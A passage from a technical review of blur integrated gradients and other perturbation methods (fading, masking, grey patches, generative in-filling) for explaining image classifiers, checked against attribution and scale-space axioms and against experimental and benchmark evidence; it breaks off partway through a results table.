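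In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn object that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes that the baseline is zero, that F is smooth and never decreases when a demand grows, and that no share is negative. More demand for water cannot make the waterworks cheaper, but a brighter pixel can lower a classifier's score. The theorem also yields only methods based on monotone paths, on which each variable moves in one direction, or on averages over such paths.

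Without these assumptions, the claim is false for monotone paths. One counterexample uses F = z₁z₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Its path raises pixel 2 to 1, then raises pixel 1 to 1, and finally lowers pixel 2 back to 0. Pixel 1 gets an attribution of 1 and pixel 2 gets −1. This method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, but no monotone path gives the same attributions, because pixel 2 would stay at 0 and both attributions would be zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn constructed another example that also satisfies affine scale invariance, which refutes the BlurIG paper's version of the claim. Its path goes once around a square before taking the diagonal.

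The claim may be true if paths can include detours. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn state a version of this as a conjecture. Even if true, it would exclude little. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can first circle the unit square n times, which gives attributions of ½ + n and ½ − n for F = z₁z₂. Attributions can therefore be arbitrarily large and still satisfy all three of Friedman's axioms.

### The repair and the blur path

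Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn restored the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no pixel receive a negative attribution if the score never falls as pixels move from their baseline values toward their input values. For smooth scores, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. Under a technical condition, the result extends to common networks whose scores have kinks.

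The proof reduces the new problem to the old one. It shifts and mirrors the variables so that the baseline is zero and every pixel increases. Then it adds to the score a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum. The proof then uses linearity to subtract the added function's attributions, which are the same on every path, as in the linear example above.

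The repaired theorem does not admit BlurIG, as a second ring shows. The input (2, 3, 0, 3) has an average of 2, and blurring gives

(2 + u − u², 2 + u², 2 − u − u², 2 + u²).

Pixel 1 has brightness 2 in both the grey baseline and the input, but on the way it rises to 2.25 and falls again. Let the score again be F = z₁z₂. Moving toward the input can only raise it, because pixel 1 has no distance to cover and pixel 2 goes up from 2 to 3. The axiom therefore forbids negative attributions. IG gives 0 and 2. BlurIG gives

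Pixel 1: ∫₀¹ (2 + u²)(1 − 2u) du = −1/6

Pixel 2: ∫₀¹ (2 + u − u²) · 2u du = 13/6.

Pixel 1 receives negative credit although its brightness is the same at both ends. Kavak and Wachinger class BlurIG among the unconstrained curves because such paths can credit pixels that do not differ from the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* considers a local form of the dummy axiom, which ignores any influence a variable has outside the range between its two end values. BlurIG violates this axiom too. On some images, such as the first ring, every pixel's brightness changes in only one direction, but the axioms must hold for all images.

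BlurIG does not satisfy affine scale invariance either. Suppose pixel 1 in the first ring is recorded in units half as large, so that its value becomes 8 instead of 4, and the score function halves that value to compensate. The blur now mixes the larger number with its neighbours, and the credit for pixel 1 doubles from 11/6 to 11/3. The attributions stay the same if all pixels change units together, which is the more relevant case for a photo because its pixels share one scale.

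Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this conflict. Sundararajan and colleagues had used a symmetry axiom to single out IG. Under this axiom, two pixels that play the same role in the score and have equal values in both input and baseline must receive equal credit. In the first ring, pixels 2 and 3 meet this condition for the score z₁(z₂ + z₃). IG gives each of them −5/2, but BlurIG gives −17/6 to pixel 2 and −11/6 to pixel 3, because light from pixel 1 reaches pixel 2 before pixel 3. Xu and colleagues reply that the axiom ignores where pixels are. They argue that this may suit language but not images, where single pixels are "never influential by themselves" and the information is in edges and textures.

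Non-decreasing positivity, which also judges each pixel separately, can be answered in a similar way. One could reasonably reject the axiom for images, but then the repaired theorem no longer supports using path methods. BlurIG satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, as every fixed path does. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) treats dividing credit along a path and selecting the path as separate problems, and Friedman's axioms address only the first. The case for the blur path therefore depends on the scale-space axioms and on how networks respond to blurred images.

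## Fading, masking and patching checked against the axioms

Most explanation methods fade the photo to a single colour or to noise, blur or grey out part of it, or use a second network to paint over a region, rather than blurring the whole photo step by step. Whether these changes obey the scale-space axioms can depend on which version of causality one applies.

### Fading to a single colour

Let s be the progress of a fade, from 0 for the photo to 1 for the baseline. Fading an image z to a constant brightness c gives

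L(x, y, s) = (1 − s) · z(x, y) + s · c.

Integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline uses this path with c = 0 and runs from s = 1 to s = 0. The path violates non-enhancement because it darkens minima. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the minimum of the signal x² + 1 falls from 1 toward 0, whereas blur raises it. Baselines of other colours also violate non-enhancement, because fading to grey brightens every maximum darker than that grey and darkens every minimum brighter than it.

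Fading to a constant never creates an extremum. It multiplies the difference between any two points by 1 − s, so the brighter point stays brighter until s reaches 1 and the image is uniform. This holds in any number of dimensions and on pixel grids. Gaussian blur can create extrema in photographs. For example, it can split a white dumbbell into two spots, while fading only dims it.

In two dimensions, fading to black satisfies only the non-creation version of causality and blur satisfies only non-enhancement, so neither version implies the other. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe non-creation as a weaker notion of causality. Fading to black also satisfies linearity, shift invariance, symmetry and, with t = −ln(1 − s) as the scale, the semigroup property, so non-enhancement is the only axiom it violates.

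That exclusion probably doesn't matter much for a classifier. The weights of an edge filter sum to zero, so a fade multiplies the filter's response by 1 − s, and no edge gets stronger. Halfway through a fade to black, a pale grey spot of brightness 0.6 on white paper darkens to 0.3, which could affect a network that responds to absolute darkness. But the spot's contrast with the paper falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

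The best-known fault of the black baseline is that black pixels get no credit. This happens because the factor zᵢ − z′ᵢ in the formula for IG is zero for a pixel that already has the baseline's colour, and it has nothing to do with causality. Another weakness is that a fade keeps every feature until the end. In an example with Inception V4, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the score for the correct label rising steeply while the photo is still very dark, then staying almost flat, so most of the credit comes from nearly black images. Neither version of causality requires a perturbation to remove anything, and one that left the photo unchanged would satisfy both.

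The maximum distance baseline is an attempt to fix the colour blindness, but it does worse by the axioms. It gives each pixel the permitted value farthest from its own, so light pixels become black and dark ones white. For a smooth ramp from black to white, this baseline is white on the left and black on the right. A fifth of the way into the fade, the brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.6, drops abruptly to 0.4 in the middle, and rises again to 0.8, so the fade has added a sharp edge to an image that had none. Sturmfels and colleagues raise a related objection, that this baseline contains a lot of information about the photo.

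### Fading to noise

A noise baseline replaces c with a random value for each pixel. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, extrema appear as soon as the fade begins. Each of the nine pixels in a three-by-three block is equally likely to be the brightest, so one pixel in nine becomes a local maximum and another one in nine a local minimum. These extrema get stronger as the noise increases, so both versions of causality fail.

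IG runs this fade in reverse. If the network responds to the speckles as they disappear, the pixels beneath them get credit. Xu and colleagues attribute the spots around their starfish to this effect, which also appears in their map for a fur coat.

Averaging the maps from several noise images divides the random part of an attribution by the square root of the number of images, so four images halve it and a hundred reduce it to a tenth. But every path still starts in noise, and averaging does not remove a response common to all the noise images. Xu and colleagues call averaging a heuristic fix and point out that it takes more computation.

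Sturmfels and colleagues recommend averaging for another reason. A pixel gets almost no credit if the random baseline happens to match the photo there, and a different random baseline usually corrects this. They describe expected gradients, a method that draws a new baseline and a random position along the path for each gradient. The baselines can also be training photos, which makes the intermediate images double exposures, with edges from the second photo that the first one lacks. These added edges violate causality too, although both ends of each path are real photographs.

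### Fading to a blurred copy

A blurred baseline with a straight path has the same end points as blur integrated gradients (BlurIG), but different images in between. It mixes the sharp photo with one heavily blurred copy:

L(·, s) = (1 − s) · z + s · (g_T ∗ z),

where g_T is the Gaussian kernel of variance T. All fine detail fades at the same rate, whereas gradual blur removes the finest detail first.

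This path can create extrema even in one dimension. In the earlier example of a dark line with two equally bright points, at positions −3 and +3, a blur of σ = 4 turns the points into one broad hill, 0.15 high in the middle. Halfway through the fade, the points still have brightness 0.57, and the hill between them is at half its height. The middle has brightness 0.075, compared with 0.071 two pixels to either side, so the line has three maxima instead of two. The middle becomes a maximum as soon as the fade begins and brightens until the end, which also violates non-enhancement. On BlurIG's path, the middle becomes a maximum only when the two original maxima merge, and it darkens from then on.

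The extra peak is faint. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss a different drawback of blurred baselines, which, like BlurIG, attribute little importance to pixels that resemble their neighbours. This bias toward fine detail depends more on the end points than on the path between them.

To compare baselines, they computed maps for 1,000 correctly classified photos. They replaced each map's highest-ranked pixels with either the mean colour or pixels from a blurred copy, and measured how far the score for the correct label fell. Uniform noise and training photos did better than most other baselines, and the blurred baseline did as well as these two when the replacement pixels came from the blurred copy. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because the object is usually in the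 middle of the photo.

Uniform noise violates both versions of causality but still did well, so violating the axioms doesn't necessarily lower a method's score on such tests. This is only weak evidence against the axioms, because the tests feed the network artificial images too. Sturmfels and colleagues raise the same objection and do not name a best baseline.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that most baselines, including black images and noise, are chosen because they look uninformative to humans. Tan instead uses the input that leaves the network most undecided, meaning the one for which its probabilities pᵢ have the greatest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. In tests on small artificial datasets with known correct explanations, the constant baseline with the greatest entropy also gave nearly the most accurate attributions. The axioms, however, concern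 the image itself. An image that leaves the network undecided can still contain a lot of structure, and fading to it may create extrema.

### Blurring only part of an image

Fong and Vedaldi avoid a global baseline by blurring only a region. A mask m assigns every pixel u a number between 0 and 1. In the notation of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, the pixel receives a Gaussian blur of width

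σ(u) = σ_max · (1 − m(u)),

so m = 1 preserves it and m = 0 blurs it fully. For a fixed mask this operation is linear, but it is not shift-invariant, because the result depends on where the photo lies relative to the mask. The theorems about Gaussian blur therefore don't apply.

Blurring only part of a step edge can create a dip in brightness. Suppose the brightness is 0 to the left of x = 0 and 1 to the right, and we blur with σ = 1 only beyond x = 0.5. From left to right, the brightness jumps from 0 to 1, drops to 0.69 at x = 0.5, and climbs back through 0.84 at x = 1 to 0.98 at x = 2. Neither the sharp image nor the fully blurred one has this dip, because their brightness never falls from left to right, so non-creation fails. Doubling the blur to σ = 2 deepens the dip to 0.60, so non-enhancement fails too. In a photo of a white object on a dark background, the dip would look like a dark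 line just inside the outline. If we move the step three units to the right and leave the mask in place, there is no dip.

A smooth mask makes the dip shallower. If σ grows steadily from 0 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 1.5, the lowest brightness beyond the step is 0.93 instead of 0.69. If σ takes two units of length to reach 1, the lowest value is 0.994. The dip never disappears completely, but it shrinks because the blur becomes strong only where the edge is too far away to have much effect.

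Fong and Vedaldi used smooth masks to stop their search from exploiting artifacts, such as the swirls along the rim of a cup. They penalised rapid changes in m and optimised a coarse 28 × 28 mask, which they enlarged and smoothed. They also shifted the photo under the mask at random by a few pixels during the search. These shifts discourage masks that work only in one exact position, which partly makes up for the missing shift invariance.

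To check the result, they simplified the finished masks and used them to delete regions from 5,000 photos with a constant colour, noise and blur. The scores fell quickly with all three, including constant colour and noise, which the search had not used. This suggests that the masks covered important regions and did not just exploit a peculiarity of blur.

Fong and colleagues built the smoothness into the mask itself. Ordinary smoothing would lower the mask below 1 in small preserved regions, so they used

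m(u) = max_v k(u − v) · m̄(v),

where m̄ is a rough mask, k is a bell-shaped kernel with a peak of 1, and the maximum runs over all pixels v. They proved that every pixel with m̄ = 1 keeps that value and that m never changes faster than k. They then searched for the mask of a given area that preserves the highest score.

For a photo of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image sharp gave a higher score than the whole photo. Blurring the rest may have removed evidence against "porcupine" or added evidence for it, and the score alone does not show which. In 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photos, the score never fell as the preserved area grew, up to the area at which it matched the original photo's score. Fong and colleagues conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily. This pattern does not rule out artifacts, because a search for the highest score would use a helpful artifact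 whatever the size of the preserved area.

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) defines artifacts as artificial edges. Its method, ShearletX, avoids them by masking shearlets instead of pixels. It breaks an image into shearlets, which are short wave patterns with a position, scale and direction, and then weakens some of them. The strengths of the shearlets decrease slowly toward finer scales at a sharp edge and quickly where the image is smooth. Multiplying these strengths by bounded numbers cannot slow the decrease, so no edge can appear where the original was smooth.

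The locally blurred step fails this test with a sharp mask, because the mask adds a jump at x = 0.5. It passes with a perfectly smooth mask, even though a shallow dip remains, so the theorem excludes new edges but not new extrema. The theorem applies only to continuous images because it depends on behavior at infinitely fine scales, which a pixel grid doesn't have.

### Grey patches

A grey patch visibly adds content to an image. On a plain white wall, it creates a dark square with four edges, which violates both versions of causality. Its advantages are that it is simple, anyone can reproduce it, and it removes everything inside the square.

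Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured the side effects of covering or greying out parts of a photo. In a photo of a freight car, a patch over part of the car lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out parts of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. They also greyed out random regions of 200 photos, 500 times each. About a fifth of the resulting images were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

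Such effects blur the map around an object. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53 × 53 pixel patch across 1,000 photos and found that even outside the box around the object, it changed the probability by 0.09 on average. Filling the same squares with realistic content reduced the average change to 0.04.

Vision transformers allow a region to be left out altogether, because they divide a photo into small squares and process each as a separate token. The tokens for a region can then be deleted. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network usually kept its original label even after losing large parts of the photo, and any new label tended to be related to the original. Deleting tokens requires no fill colour, and the scale-space axioms do not apply because the network does not receive a complete image. The method does not work for convolutional networks, but Jain and colleagues reduced the problem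 there by retraining the network on photos with missing patches.

### Generated in-filling

In-filling replaces a region with content that a second network generates from the surroundings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, based it on a definition of what it means for a classifier not to see a region. If r is the region and z₋ᵣ the rest of the photo, the probability of a label should be the average over all plausible contents of r:

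p(label | z₋ᵣ) = E[p(label | z₋ᵣ, zᵣ)], with zᵣ drawn from p(zᵣ | z₋ᵣ).

The in-filling network supplies samples of zᵣ. If it replaces a bird with leaves, it creates new edges and extrema, so it violates causality by design. The network is also non-linear, so the theorems would not apply even if it added no edges or extrema. The argument for in-filling is that the result resembles the photos the classifier was trained on. Satisfying causality does not ensure this resemblance, and heavily blurred images lack it.

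Some evidence supports the approach. Chang and colleagues measured how much of each map lay outside the box around the object, and their strongest in-filling network gave the lowest share. This measure counts all background as irrelevant, even if the classifier uses it. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the birds from 1,000 photos in four ways and tested whether a classifier could still identify the species. It was correct for 26.4% of the photos after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after in-filling and 4.4% after filling with noise. Blurring had left much of the birds' shape and colour in place. The low rate for noise does not show that noise is the best choice, because a fill can also lower the rate by interfering with the classification.

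In-filling can fail in the opposite direction by putting the object back. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) masked three rose hips, but the mask missed a thin border of the fruit, and the in-filling network LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from that border. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the rose hips would have seemed unimportant. Enlarging the mask by eight pixels made LaMa paint background instead. Similarly, when Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and filled in everything around it, their network pasted feathers and beaks into the background.

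Generated content is not always realistic either. Lindl and colleagues compared altered photos with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in a network's internal features. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa and 30.5 for filling each region with its mean colour. It was 56.5 for DeepFill, an older in-filling network from the same family that Agarwal and Nguyen used, so by this measure DeepFill's results were less realistic than flat patches of colour.

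Realism matters most where experts have to judge the altered images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva et al., 2025) cites medical studies that replace tumours or lesions with healthy tissue. A doctor can interpret the difference between the same scan with and without a lesion more easily than the effect of a blurred or grey area. However, the explanation then depends on the inpainting network as well as the classifier, and an error in the inpainting can look like a property of the classifier.

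The table lists what each perturbation guarantees for every two-dimensional image.

| Perturbation | Creates no extrema | Enhances no extrema | Possible artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur of the whole image | no | yes | one object splits into two spots |
| Fade to one colour | yes | no | a pale spot turns dark |
| Fade to noise | no | no | stray spots in the map |
| Fade to a blurred copy | no | no | a faint peak between two lights |
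| Blur inside a mask | no | no | a line along the mask's border |
| Grey patch | no | no | edges that suggest a puzzle or maze |
| Generated in-filling | no | no | a rebuilt or invented object |

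## Experiments and case reports: what classifiers recognise as an image is blurred

The scale-space axioms don't predict which label a network will assign to a blurred image. Xu and colleagues recorded these labels to support their claim that blurred images are more natural intermediate steps than darkened or noisy ones. Other researchers have since tested many networks on blurred images, usually for reasons unrelated to attribution.

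### The last wrong label

If a network classifies a photo correctly, its predicted label must change from wrong to right somewhere on the path from the baseline to that photo. Xu and colleagues reasoned that on a natural path, the last wrong label should be one that a person would find plausible. They sampled 100 ImageNet classes and 50 correctly classified photos from each. For every photo, they found the last wrong label on the blur path and on the straight paths that integrated gradients (IG) takes from a noise image and from a black one.

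Xu and colleagues compared labels using WordNet rather than human judgement. WordNet is a database that arranges concepts in a tree, with "Maltese" below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". The distance between two labels is the number of steps up from one to their lowest common ancestor plus the number of steps down to the other, so two breeds directly under the same heading are 2 apart. The last wrong label was on average 8.59 steps from the true one for blur and 9.17 for noise. They state that blur had the lowest average of the three paths but give no figure for the black baseline.

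The difference of 0.58 is small compared with its variation between classes. Xu and colleagues tested whether it exceeds a margin of 0.25, using one pair of averages per class, and obtained t = 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660. If the true difference were exactly 0.25, a result at least this high would occur about 4.9% of the time, just under the usual limit of 5%. With a margin of 0.26, the test would have failed. They do not explain why they chose 0.25. With a margin of zero, the same data give t ≈ 2.9, which is fairly good evidence that blur has some advantage, but not that the advantage is large.

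These figures also imply that the difference varies between classes with a standard deviation of about 2. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, noise did better than blur in almost four out of ten classes. Both averages are high, at about 9. That distance means going up four or five levels in the tree and down again, so the last wrong label was usually not a close relative of the true one. The paper does not give the distance for randomly chosen labels, which would show how much better than chance either path is.

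Noise did better than blur on some classes, including lemon. On the path from noise, the most frequent last wrong label for lemon was "jackfruit", another fruit. On the blur path it was "ping-pong ball", which is far from "lemon" in WordNet but looks more like a lemon than a jackfruit does. For the junco, a small bird, the noise path most often gave "stingray", which resembles it in neither meaning nor shape. Blur had the lower average WordNet distance, even though WordNet measures only similarity of meaning and so penalises the mistakes one would expect from an image that has lost its texture but kept its outline.

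### Lost information or new evidence

Blurring the lemon can be described either as only removing evidence against "ping-pong ball", the dimpled skin, or as adding a feature of ping-pong balls, a smooth surface. The pixels change in the same way under both descriptions, so the theorems about extrema cannot show which is right.

The full set of probabilities can help distinguish an image that has only lost information from one that has gained evidence for another object. The network's probability should spread over similar labels in the first case and concentrate on the other object in the second. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of spreading. They blurred a photo of a golden retriever with σ = 3, 6 and 9 pixels and classified it with VGG11, an older convolutional network. The most probable single label was wrong at the two strongest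 levels. They then added up the probabilities within each branch of the class tree and chose the most specific branch with more than half of the total. As the blur increased, the chosen branch changed from "golden retriever" to "hunting dog" and then to "carnivore", all of which are correct.

*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) found a similar pattern in VGG-16, which often misclassified blurred photos but spread its probability over more labels than it did for sharp ones. However, *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (2024) found that blur also has a systematic effect. In a plot of a network's internal features for objects, the blurred photos had all moved in the same direction, away from the sharp ones. The loss of detail alone could cause this shift, but so could a response to smoothness itself.

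The histogram for lemons counts only the top labels, so it doesn't show whether the probability was spread out or concentrated on "ping-pong ball".

A violin recording avoids part of this problem. Xu and colleagues blurred it step by step and classified it with a modified ResNet-50 trained on AudioSet, a collection of labelled sounds. As the blur increased, the strongest label changed from "violin" to "synthesizer", then to "singing bowl", "sine wave" and finally "silence". The labels for seven other violin recordings changed in much the same way. Xu and colleagues consider this sequence natural because synthesizers and singing bowls sound smoother than violins.

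This network can assign several labels to one recording, such as "violin" and "music", so its scores need not add up to one. The score for "synthesizer" therefore can't have risen just because the score for "violin" fell, as could happen with ImageNet probabilities. AudioSet also has a label for silence. ImageNet has no label for an empty picture, so a network trained on it has to divide its probability among 1,000 kinds of content even when the image is a grey rectangle.

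The paper doesn't specify whether the blur was applied to the sound wave or to the spectrogram, the picture of frequencies over time that the network receives. The sequence of labels fits blurring of the sound wave, which removes the high overtones first and leaves a nearly pure tone. In that case the signal is one-dimensional and the strict guarantee that blurring cannot add extrema applies, but the scores for other instruments still rose.

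### The scale at which a label appears

The scales at which a network recognises something are among the most reliable results of blur integrated gradients (BlurIG), because anyone can check them against the network's scores for the blurred images.

Xu and colleagues compared images of a steel arch bridge and a Maltese dog. Most of the bridge's score appeared as the blur decreased from σ = 6 to σ = 3, and most of the dog's as it decreased from σ = 3 to σ = 0. They conclude that the network recognises the bridge by its coarse structure and the dog by fine detail. Object size is unlikely to explain the difference, since dogs and bridges usually appear equally large in ImageNet photos.

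*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) includes a conversion between blur and eyesight. By that conversion, a blur of σ = 3 on a picture 299 pixels wide, the usual input size for the Inception-ResNet-v2 network in this example, corresponds to eyesight of about 20/150, and σ = 6 to about 20/300. Someone with 20/300 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal vision can see from 300 feet.

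The result may depend on the list of labels as much as on the objects. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds but only a few kinds of bridge, so a network needs fine detail to tell a Maltese from other breeds. The golden retriever example supports this reading, because at σ = 6 VGG11 no longer gave the right breed but its probabilities still favoured hunting dogs. If the label being explained were "dog", the score might appear at a much coarser scale.

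The attributions for the violin recording also depended on the label. For "violin", the attributions in the upper half of the frequency range were positive and about 19 times as large as the negative ones in the lower half. For "music", the signs were reversed, although one might expect the network to infer "music" from the violin. The printed ratio for "music" is −33 to 1, with the high frequencies first. This would make the total negative, but completeness requires a positive total if the score for "music" falls as the recording is blurred. The numbers may be in the wrong order. One could test the finding by filtering out the high frequencies and checking whether the score for "violin" falls while the score for "music" does not.

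### What single cases can show

Xu and colleagues also present maps for individual photos. A single map can show that a problem occurs but not how often, and it needs a separate check of what the network actually used.

The starfish example has no such check. Its map from a noise baseline shows stray spots outside the starfish, which could be artifacts or could mean that the network is using the background. Repeating the calculation with new noise would help to tell which, because spots caused by one particular noise image should move.

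The eggnog case is stronger. The network correctly classified a container as "eggnog", and only BlurIG highlighted the printed packaging label. IG and Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse maps from a network's later layers, highlighted the top of the container instead. Xu and colleagues then gave the network containers of similar shape and colour without a label, and it classified them as "water jug". The print therefore probably mattered. But these were different containers, which may have differed in other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the top alone could be enough to identify eggnog.

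In the experiment closest to a practical use, a network based on Inception V4 graded diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs. In one photo, which specialists had graded as moderate, IG with a noise baseline highlighted some of the lesions, but also an overexposed bright spot on the optic disc. BlurIG highlighted the lesions but not the overexposed spot. In a photo of more advanced disease, both methods highlighted the abnormal new blood vessels on the optic disc, while Grad-CAM gave that region negative values. The noise baseline also produced many spots with no apparent medical meaning.

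This favours BlurIG only if the network also ignored the glare. A network can learn to rely on camera faults, and a doctor would want the map to show when that has happened. BlurIG also gives little credit to pixels inside uniform areas, such as an overexposed patch, so it might have missed the spot whether or not the network used it. Darkening the spot and having the network grade the photo again would show whether the glare had affected the grade.

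### Newer networks

The networks in these cases are now history. They are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, and many newer networks cope better with blur.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tested ten networks on 800 photos from 16 broad categories. With a blur of σ = 2, five convolutional networks kept 68% of their original accuracy on average, and five vision transformers kept 84%. The two groups overlapped, as EfficientNet, a convolutional network, kept 75% and a standard vision transformer kept 73%. The lowest figure was 64%, for both ResNet-50 and the much newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and the highest was 93%, for the transformer DeiT3. The transformers' advantage grew with stronger blur.

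Some systems that answer questions about images lose little accuracy with this amount of blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was correct on 97% of the test images with or without a blur of σ = 2. A version with 3 billion parameters lost 4 percentage points. The test used only 100 images, which may have been unusually simple.

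A typical BlurIG path goes far beyond σ = 2. If it starts at σ = 50 and uses equal steps in σ, only 4% of its images have a blur of σ = 2 or less. Most of the gradients therefore come from images much blurrier than those that had already reduced the convolutional networks' accuracy by about a third.

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which kind of detail a network used. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, compared Gaussian blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. Local changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the original photo after Gaussian blur with σ = 2, and 0.86 after bilateral filtering. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with the bilateral filter, compared with 64% for the ResNet-50 that Jiang and colleagues tested with Gaussian blur. The studies trained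 and scored their networks differently, but the gap is consistent with Gaussian blur weakening outlines along with texture. A network may therefore need a sharp photo of the Maltese to detect the outline of its face as well as its fur.

The best recent evidence that blurred images are natural comes from comparing classifiers with people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred test images for a large vision transformer and compared its mistakes with those of people who had seen the unblurred images for a fifth of a second. Their measure of agreement is 0 if the network and a person make mistakes on the same images no more often than expected by chance, and 1 if they always do. A blur of σ = 2.5 raised the agreement from 0.28 to 0.37, close to the 0.43 between two people. The network's accuracy fell from 78% to 72%,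 which is also the human average on these difficult images. With stronger blur, the agreement eventually fell.

Wolff and colleagues attribute this to human vision, which is less sensitive to fine detail at such short viewing times. A Gaussian blur of about σ = 2.5 reproduces this loss well. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that blur suits perception, but only for the mildly blurred end of the path.

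The same experiment used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the transformer classified an image as one of these two objects, it chose the one that matched the shape in 60% of cases. After blurring, it did so in 96%. BlurIG adds up the network's responses to blurred images, where the network relies on shape much more than it does in the sharp photo. A BlurIG map that emphasises outlines could therefore exaggerate their importance for the original classification.

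### The effect of training

A network's response to blur also depends on whether it was trained on blurred images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a convolutional network trained only on sharp images correctly classified about 20% of test images blurred at σ = 2. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to more than 80%. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a vision transformer after further training on 10,000 blurred photos. Its accuracy on new blurred photos improved more when the training photos were more strongly blurred.

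Two networks can therefore give the same outputs for every sharp photo and still have different BlurIG maps, because one has learned to recognise blurred objects. The maps would reflect a real difference between the networks, but on images that neither may ever receive in use. Training a network on blurred images would make the images on the path more familiar to it, but the map would then explain the retrained network, not the original.

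Results from everyday photographs may not carry over to medicine. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) tested networks on small images of single cells. Vision transformers were the most accurate with and without blur, but their accuracy fell most steeply as the blur increased. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for ordinary photos rely mainly on shape, while those for medical images rely more on colour. BlurIG cannot attribute a classification to an image's overall tint, even if the diagnosis depends on it.

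### Confident answers to nearly empty images

At the start of the path, the image should contain no information, and ideally the network would not favour any label. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested this with images that people would consider empty or meaningless. A ResNet-50 confidently assigned labels to most of them. Their baselines included single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They did not include Gaussian blur, but one of them, the photo's average colour, is the image that unlimited blur with mirrored borders would produce. Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off: the more information a baseline removed, the further the image moved from the training data, as measured by the network's internal features.

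Heavy blur seems to have the same drawback. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) describes strongly blurred images as significantly out-of-distribution. When Murphy and Shrestha applied BlurIG to ImageNet photos in 2026, they started the path at σ = 10 because the software's default of 50 gave worse results on all their measures. On a picture 299 pixels wide, σ = 50 corresponds to eyesight of roughly 20/2,500.

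The evidence on confidence is mixed. VGG-16 became less certain when it misclassified blurred photos. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) asked newer vision-language models to state their confidence in their answers about damaged images. For out-of-focus images, their stated confidence was close to their accuracy but somewhat too high. Neither study tested blur as strong as σ = 50, and a network's behavior on moderately blurred photos may not predict its response to an almost uniform rectangle.

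Because labels compete for probability, a confident wrong label at the start of the path can distort the map. If a network labels the grey rectangle "envelope", the probability of "lemon" can rise only because the emerging photo looks less like an envelope. Recording the top labels along the path would reveal this and requires no computation beyond what BlurIG already does.

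## Benchmarks of the finished explanation maps

Benchmarks score an attribution method by checking many of its finished maps. Some compare the maps with regions people have marked. Others delete or restore the pixels that a map ranks highest and record how the network's output changes. Both kinds test the scale-space axioms only indirectly, because they don't examine the images along the path.

### Marked regions and ranked pixels

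Annotators mark a region by drawing a box around an object or tracing its outline. The most common score is the AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. A random map scores about 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. The F1 score applies a cut-off to the map and combines the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the region with the share of the region that is highlighted.

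Stray spots beside a starfish lower these scores, whether the perturbation created them or the network used the background. An artifact inside the bounding box does not lower the scores and may even raise them.

Deletion tests replace pixels from highest attribution to lowest and record how quickly the probability of the label falls. Insertion tests start from an image made only of replacement pixels and restore the real ones in the same order. These tests run the network, so they could in principle expose a stray spot, because deleting a part of the photo that the network ignored should change nothing. But deletion also perturbs the image and can add new features, as the flatworm with black squares showed. AUC, deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so they miss any artifact that changes the size of the attributions but not their ranking.

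### The 2020 results

Xu and colleagues compared blur integrated gradients (BlurIG) with other methods on 9,684 ImageNet photos with bounding boxes and 141 retinal photos with outlined lesions. They used Inception-v1 as the network for the ImageNet photos.

| Method | ImageNet AUC | ImageNet F1 | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
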